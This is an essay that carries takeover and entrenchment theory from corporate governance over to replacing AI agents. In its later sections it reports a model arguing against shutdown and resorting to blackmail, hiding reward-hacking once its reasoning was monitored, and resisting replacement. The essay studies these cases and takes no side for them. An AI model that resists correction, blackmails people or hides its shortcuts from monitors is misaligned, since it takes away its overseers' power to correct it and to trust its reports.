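Nobody can buy control of a firm's AI agent against the firm's wishes, because the agent has no shares to buy. The firm also doesn't need a bidder to remove the agent, because it already has the power that a bidder pays a premium for. It keeps the whole gain from a better agent, so the hold-out problem doesn't arise.

The firm may, however, lack anybody who wants to use that power. A rival vendor can help because it profits from finding out that the firm is making a mistake. If the manager who runs the agent refuses to consider a change, the rival can go to the finance director and offer to work alongside the incumbent for a month. Its claims will be self-serving, but the firm can check them on its own invoices before committing, whereas a takeover bidder has to buy the company before anyone learns whether the plan works.

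Free riding can return inside the firm. Suppose five departments use the same agent, a trial of a rival costs $20,000, and a better agent would save each department $8,000 a year. No department will pay for the trial from its own budget, since each would do better to wait for another to pay. The firm as a whole would gain $20,000 in the first year, so head office should pay.

The same thing happens among a vendor's customers. If one large customer's threat to leave makes the vendor cut its list price, every customer benefits, so each has a reason to let somebody else make the threat.

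### What falling prices do and don't discipline

Rivals for an agent's work appear far more often than hostile bidders for a company. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, by 66 percent a quarter, and the rate had slowed to 32 percent two years later. They suggest that a vendor can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down.

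In one example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. OpenAI makes both models, so a customer could have gotten the lower price without changing vendors. But a customer whose instructions and scripts worked only with o3 would have had to rebuild them first or keep paying whatever OpenAI charged for o3.

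The price figures therefore show how good the alternatives are, not how many customers switch to them. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, concludes that vendor loyalty has limited appeal when prices fall this fast, but this is a judgement about what customers should do, not a count of those who have switched. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because firms may stay with a vendor that matches rivals' offers or may be unable to leave. Researchers face the same problem with hostile takeovers, which are rare both when managers behave well and when their defences work.

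The wholesaler pays its vendor $4,000 a week and spends another $4,000 correcting the agent's mistakes. A rival that charged a thirteenth as much would cost $308 a week. If it made no more mistakes than the incumbent, it would repay the $70,000 handover cost within 19 weeks. But a rival that charged nothing and made twice as many mistakes would cost the wholesaler the same $8,000 a week it spends now. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reason is that the price of an answer doesn't include the cost of correcting mistakes.

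The wholesaler also cannot switch agents every time a price falls. Changing agents every quarter would cost $280,000 a year in handovers, more than the $208,000 it pays its vendor. Low prices can also lead to dependence. If a vendor is selling below cost to win customers, it will want to recover its losses from those who can no longer leave.

Rivalry improves models mainly because customers drop bad ones and vendors train better ones. It probably doesn't discipline the model itself, at least not directly. A chief executive who hears of a possible bid may cut waste to keep his job, but a model that has no stake in staying won't match invoices more carefully because a customer is testing a rival. A model that has learned to defend its position might defend it slightly harder, as Migliarini and colleagues' test suggests.

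Competition does discipline the vendor, which loses revenue when customers leave. If prices are published, customers who can't leave benefit too, unless the vendor negotiates each renewal separately or charges a firm to export its own records.

### When rivals can't see the inherited work

Competitors are less of a threat to a vendor if they can't tell how much work replacing it would take. Suppose a challenger offers to move the wholesaler's invoice matching to its own agent for a fixed price. The new agent would save the wholesaler $104,000 over the next year. The move will cost the challenger $20,000 if the present agent's notes record only a few special rules, but $120,000 if they record hundreds. The two cases are equally likely, and only the present vendor, which stores the notes, knows which is true.

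An account full of exceptions is also expensive for the present vendor to serve, so the vendor will cut its price to keep a simple account and let an awkward one go. If the challenger quotes the average, $70,000, it would win only the awkward accounts and lose $50,000 on each. It could avoid the loss by quoting $120,000, but that is more than the wholesaler would save. The challenger therefore makes no serious offer, and the wholesaler goes on paying the full price even if its account is a simple one that a competitor could take over for $20,000.

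Stiglitz and Edlin's argument also applies with a vendor in place of the manager. An agent that keeps its rules in a private format has the same effect on competitors as a chief executive who invests in projects that only he understands, even if nobody hid anything on purpose.

The wholesaler can fix this by letting two challengers study its logs, with customers' bank details removed, inside its own systems for two weeks before they quote. If the account turns out to be simple, one of them can offer to move it for a little over $20,000. The wholesaler then gains nearly $84,000, either by switching or by getting a similar cut from its present vendor. If the account is awkward, the wholesaler keeps its present vendor and knows why. The inspection is worth about $42,000 on average, so the wholesaler should spend no more than that on it, counting staff time and the risk of showing its records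 to outsiders.

The current vendor's response is the best sign of whether the competition is real. If it lowers its renewal price after a challenger does well in a trial, the competition is working, even if the wholesaler never switches. If it keeps the price the same, it probably believes the wholesaler is stuck. When a challenger asks to see the records and then declines to quote, the wholesaler can learn a good deal about what the agent has left behind by calling to ask why.

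### Dividing the work

Hostile bidders made much of their money by selling a company's divisions to people who could run them better. A firm can likewise split up the work of an agent that does several jobs and give each job to the model that does it best. Suppose the wholesaler's agent also answers suppliers' emails and forecasts payments, and each job has a different best rival. The figures for those two jobs are invented.

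| Job | Weekly cost, incumbent | Weekly cost, best rival | Handover cost | Gain from switching over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | $8,000 | $6,000 | $70,000 | $34,000 |
| Answering emails | $3,000 | $3,200 | $25,000 | −$35,400 |
| Forecasting payments | $1,500 | $900 | $10,000 | $21,200 |

Moving all three jobs gains the wholesaler $19,800 over the year. Leaving the emails with the incumbent raises the gain to $55,200, but the agents then have to share information, since answering a supplier's email about a late payment requires the invoice records. If that link costs $400 a week to maintain, the gain is $34,400 and dividing the work is still better. At $700 a week the gain is $18,800, and moving everything is slightly better.

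The cost of the link depends partly on what the incumbent has built. The three jobs look inseparable if the incumbent's emails, invoices and forecasts all draw on one private file, but a different agent can take over any of them if each job reads and writes ordinary tables. The wholesaler can make the link cheaper by settling the format of those tables before it invites anyone to compete. Forecasts are a sensible job to move first because they cost little to hand over, and the vendor that takes them on will learn how the wholesaler's records work, which will help it quote for the invoices later.

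A vendor may offer to do one job at a loss to get into the firm, whether or not its agent does that job well, much like a threatened manager who overpays for a division. The wholesaler should compare the forecasts with what it paid out, and ask what the price will be in the second year.

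## Making replacement acceptable to the incumbent

Rival vendors, tested successors and strict directors all make an incumbent more likely to lose the job, which gives a manager more reason to entrench himself. A board can also reduce that motive. Shleifer and Vishny report a 1983 conjecture by Harry and Linda DeAngelo that shareholders might want to give managers voting control or a lucrative golden parachute, because a manager who feels safe, or who will leave rich, has less need to make himself indispensable.

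### Which managers severance would stop

Suppose a chief executive whose job is threatened can save it by having the company pay $40 million for a business worth $30 million under his management. The job is worth $6 million to him over his remaining years, and he owns 5 percent of the shares. The purchase costs him $0.5 million through his shares, so he makes it. If the board had promised him $6 million on dismissal, he would do slightly better by leaving. The shareholders would pay $6 million instead of losing $10 million, and they would get a better manager.

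The promise avoids a loss only if the manager would otherwise have made the purchase. If one in three threatened managers would do so, the board spends $6 million each time to avoid an average loss of $3.3 million, and getting better successors sooner has to make up the remaining $2.7 million.

Severance doesn't stop the railroad's chief executive from overspending to raise his pay, because he is in no danger of dismissal. It even strengthens his position slightly in pay negotiations, because replacing him would now cost the company another $6 million. The board would have to fix his pay in advance to remove his incentive to overspend.

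Almazan and Suarez (2003), in *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures*, arrive at a similar remedy from the opposite worry. In their model, a manager may put too little effort into making the company work better under him if the board is likely to replace him before he benefits. Suppose a reorganisation would cost him the equivalent of $1 million in effort and earn him a $1.5 million bonus if he is still there when it succeeds. With a 60 percent chance of surviving, the bonus is worth $0.9 million to him and he doesn't reorganise. With an 80 percent chance, it is worth $1.2 million and he does. Almazan and Suarez conclude that shareholders can benefit from combining some entrenchment, meaning the manager's influence over whether the board replaces him, with a sizeable severance package. A board could also just raise the bonus, so their argument is about the best mixture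 of bonus, entrenchment and severance.

Severance can also encourage an incumbent to reveal information. In *Incentives for CEOs to Exit*, Inderst and Mueller ask how a company can get a chief executive to admit that its strategy should change when he may lose his job as a result. Suppose he expects $3 million in salary if he keeps quiet. He will speak up only for severance of at least $3 million. Paying him partly in share options reduces the severance needed, because the options will be worth little under a failing strategy. If he gets $1 million in salary and the rest in options, $1 million of severance is enough.

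### What happened when companies adopted parachutes

Lambert and Larcker found in 1985 that share prices rose by about 3 percent on average when companies adopted golden parachutes. Investors may have expected the executives to stop fighting good offers. But boards often consider parachutes when they expect a bid, so investors may simply have taken the announcement as a sign that one was coming.

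Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2014) studied more companies over more years, and their results were mixed. Companies with parachutes had higher expected gains from takeover premiums, at least partly because parachutes changed executives' incentives. But companies that adopted parachutes had poor share returns around the time of adoption and afterwards. Executives may relax once they no longer fear a takeover, or they may accept bad deals because they are paid either way. Neither study examined whether executives with parachutes made fewer entrenching investments, so the DeAngelos' conjecture remains largely untested.

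Parachutes can also entrench a manager, as Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge. In *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance*, Cremers, Masconale and Sepe (2016) argue that the effect of protecting managers depends on who grants the protection. Using data from 1978 to 2008, they dispute the common view that protecting incumbents lowers a company's value, and they defend arrangements that require shareholder approval. The same distinction is sensible for severance, between payments that owners offer in exchange for something and payments that managers arrange for themselves.

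### Protection from being dismissed by mistake

Boards sometimes dismiss a chief executive who isn't at fault. A bad year may be due to the oil price, and angry shareholders may not know or care. In the model of Fisman and colleagues (2014), weak governance protects poor chief executives, but it also shields the board from pressure by biased or badly informed shareholders. Their data on dismissals at large American companies between 1994 and 2007 fit best with weak governance improving dismissal decisions, perhaps because shielded boards could take a longer view. This finding is about averages and depends on a statistical model.

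A firm can misjudge an AI agent the same way, but it has a cheaper remedy. The wholesaler's alternative overtook the incumbent only in its fifth week, so promising a newcomer five weeks would protect it from being judged too early. Promising it six months would not improve the judgement, and if another agent with a similar advantage of $2,000 a week appeared just after the trial, the remaining 21 weeks of the promise would cost $42,000. The firm can also reverse a mistaken replacement if the old model is still on sale, whereas a board can rarely bring back a chief executive it has humiliated.

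### Why a chief executive stops asking for advice

Directors advise the chief executive as well as judging him, and *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) argues that these two jobs conflict. A chief executive who tells the board about his difficulties gets better advice, but he also gives the directors more to hold against him. He may therefore tell an independent board very little, so shareholders can do better with a friendlier one.

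Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, add dismissal, pay and AI. In their model, a chief executive makes an effort to find an opportunity, such as a deal, and then assesses it. The difficulty of the assessment and her knowledge are both numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and nobody can observe either. She assesses the opportunity correctly if her knowledge is at least as great as the difficulty, which happens half the time.

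When the incumbent asks for help, the board learns that she could not solve a problem, and its best guess of her knowledge falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Its guess for an untried successor is still 1/2. A board that always picked the better prospect would dismiss her for asking, and she would learn not to ask. Shareholders therefore do best with a board that will sometimes keep her when somebody better is available.

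Suppose she can now privately consult an AI model at almost no cost, and it solves every problem up to a difficulty of 0.7. It will solve only 49 percent of the problems she can't, because those tend to be harder, but she no longer has to take that 49 percent to the board. To keep her talking to the board, the shareholders have to make it even friendlier. This lowers her risk of dismissal, and they cut her pay by just enough to offset that benefit. She ends up more entrenched but no better off, and the company is worth less.

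AI can also make the chief executive better at her own work, which raises the company's value, but in that case too the best board is friendlier and the pay is lower. Giving AI to the directors weakens these effects, and would reverse them only if it helped directors considerably more than it helped chief executives.

Ferreira and Li offer a theory, with no data on boards, but they cite experiments in which people who had an AI answer available largely stopped saying "I don't know", answered far more questions and were right less often. The theoretical result also depends on the consultation being private. If the firm logs what its managers ask, asking the model may be as risky for a manager as asking the board, and she may use a model on her own phone instead.

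The same thing can happen with an agent in the manager's place. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is unsure about 300 invoices a week. If it asks the staff about each one, the answers cost $2 apiece in staff time, or $600. If it guesses and gets half wrong, correcting 150 invoices at $10 each costs $1,500. But a manager who ranks agents by how much they finish without help will choose the one that guesses. The wholesaler would do better to rank them by total cost, counting each question as a $2 expense with no further penalty.

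### Severance for the people around the agent

Severance is simplest to use with the human incumbents. The Formula One engineer who alone understood the strategy spreadsheet had nothing to gain from explaining it. The team could have promised him another good post, plus a bonus once a colleague had run the spreadsheet alone for a race weekend. The condition matters because a payment just for leaving would have rewarded him for taking the knowledge with him.

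Similarly, a vendor can charge for helping a customer switch. When the wholesaler ran the incumbent's model without its notes, the model's errors cost an extra $11,000 before it caught up. If the notes would help a rival's model as much, the wholesaler should be willing to pay the vendor up to $11,000 to export them in a plain, readable format. It should agree on the price while the vendor is still trying to win the contract.

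An early termination fee looks similar but discourages replacement. The wholesaler would gain $34,000 by switching for a year. A $40,000 charge would wipe out that gain, and the vendor would have done nothing to earn the fee beyond writing it into the contract.

### What Anthropic promises its retired models

Whether the model itself needs anything of this kind became a practical question in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 described fictional scenarios in which the model learned that its operators were about to take it offline and replace it. Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. In the best-known scenario, the model read in a company's email that the executive responsible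 for wiping it was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

Anthropic responded partly by changing how it retires models. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic did both.

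Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter because it had asked for somewhere to publish its "musings and reflections". Anthropic made no similar promise for other models. Its *Model deprecations* page lists Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 as also retired in 2026, with Opus 4.5 to follow in January 2027. Preserving the weights has therefore not slowed replacement.

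It doesn't help customers much either, since requests to a retired model fail. Customers get at least 60 days' notice. The wholesaler's alternative took four weeks to settle in, so 60 days is enough to test one replacement and move to it, but leaves little time for a second attempt.

Anthropic argues that a model will have less reason to resist replacement if it expects milder terms. This repeats the DeAngelos' conjecture and has the same gap in the evidence, because Anthropic has not shown that a model behaves better in replacement tests when it knows about the commitments. An executive can also sue if the company doesn't pay the golden parachute, whereas a model has only the company's word and knows of the promise only if someone puts it in its training data or instructions.

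### What happens when candour carries a penalty

A developer can also make replacement and correction less threatening by not punishing a model for what it admits. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read it. During training, models sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, for example by altering a test so that it passes. A supervisor who sees a model planning this is tempted to lower the model's score.

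Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case where this happened by accident, in a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the figures that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes from the report, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

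Suppose the number of shortcuts grew by that same 26 percent. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the model admitted 888 and hid 112. By the end there would be 1,260, of which it would admit about 801 and hide about 459. A supervisor who counted only admissions would report a 10 percent improvement.

In a comparable run, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the graders. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which might have grown with training anyway. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason for Google not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

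The parallel with Ferreira and Li's chief executive is close, but fear isn't needed to explain the model's silence. Training reinforced silence because it scored well. A firm that deploys an agent without training it can recreate the problem on a small scale. If staff delete notes that admit a mistake, or drop whichever agent reports the most problems, they will be left with the notes and agents that disclose the least. Staff should correct a reported shortcut like any other error, but judge the agent by a random sample of its finished work, counting errors the same whether or not the agent reported them. They should not forgive reported errors altogether, because an agent could then cut corners freely as long as it said so.

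### Training a model not to mind

A board can't change what its chief executive wants. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that the closest it can come is to appoint one whose own aims happen to lead to good investments. A developer can change a model's behaviour directly, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports which methods worked. The study used older Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and averaged results across three kinds of fictional scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime.

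| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (million tokens) | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 | 1% |

The model improved a great deal when it was shown the reasons for the right choice, but barely when it was shown only the choice. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples resembling the tests did not improve results on broader audits, which it had not been designed for. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma did improve those results, even though the AI had nothing at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on examples like the tests, had a blackmail rate close to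 zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had to act alone in a dramatic plot, they think, it fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. They therefore tried training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit lasted through later rounds of training. They warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

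Later models do better in outside tests too. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful behaviour by agents, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved acceptably and explained its reasons fully in 99.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 85.4 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

These results are encouraging about blackmail but give almost no information about record-keeping. No test checked whether the model left notes that a successor could follow, and an agent that doesn't object to being replaced may still leave poor records. A vendor also has more reason to train its model to give way to the vendor's own next model than to a competitor's, and Migliarini and colleagues found that some models yield more readily to a successor from the same vendor. If a vendor cites a low score on a well-known replacement test, the firm should ask for results on situations the model wasn't trained for, including one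 where the successor comes from another company.

### Is there anybody to compensate?

Severance can persuade an executive to accept replacement because he wants the money. If an AI agent has no interests, as Darapaneni and colleagues hold, a promise to preserve it does not compensate it. The Decoder reports that some critics of the arrangements for Claude Opus 3 worry that Anthropic is humanising its models and that philosophical caution has become hard to distinguish from marketing.

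Others think Anthropic has done too little. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), written for Anima Labs, a research group that objects to how companies retire models, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so. Kutasov and colleagues would probably count that as progress, but Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, at some cost to themselves. Models' answers about retirement can't settle which reading is right, because training shapes those answers, and a model that no longer minded retirement would sound much like one that had learned not to complain.

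Anthropic gives safety and the models' possible welfare as separate reasons for keeping the weights of retired models, and the safety reason doesn't depend on the welfare one. A model could resist replacement because it was imitating a character in a story, and a gentler story might then lead to gentler behaviour even if the model had nothing to lose. A firm can test this by asking the agent twice whether to replace it, once with a true statement that the firm will archive its notes and the vendor will keep its weights, and once without. If the advice is the same both times, the statement does no good and the firm can leave it out.
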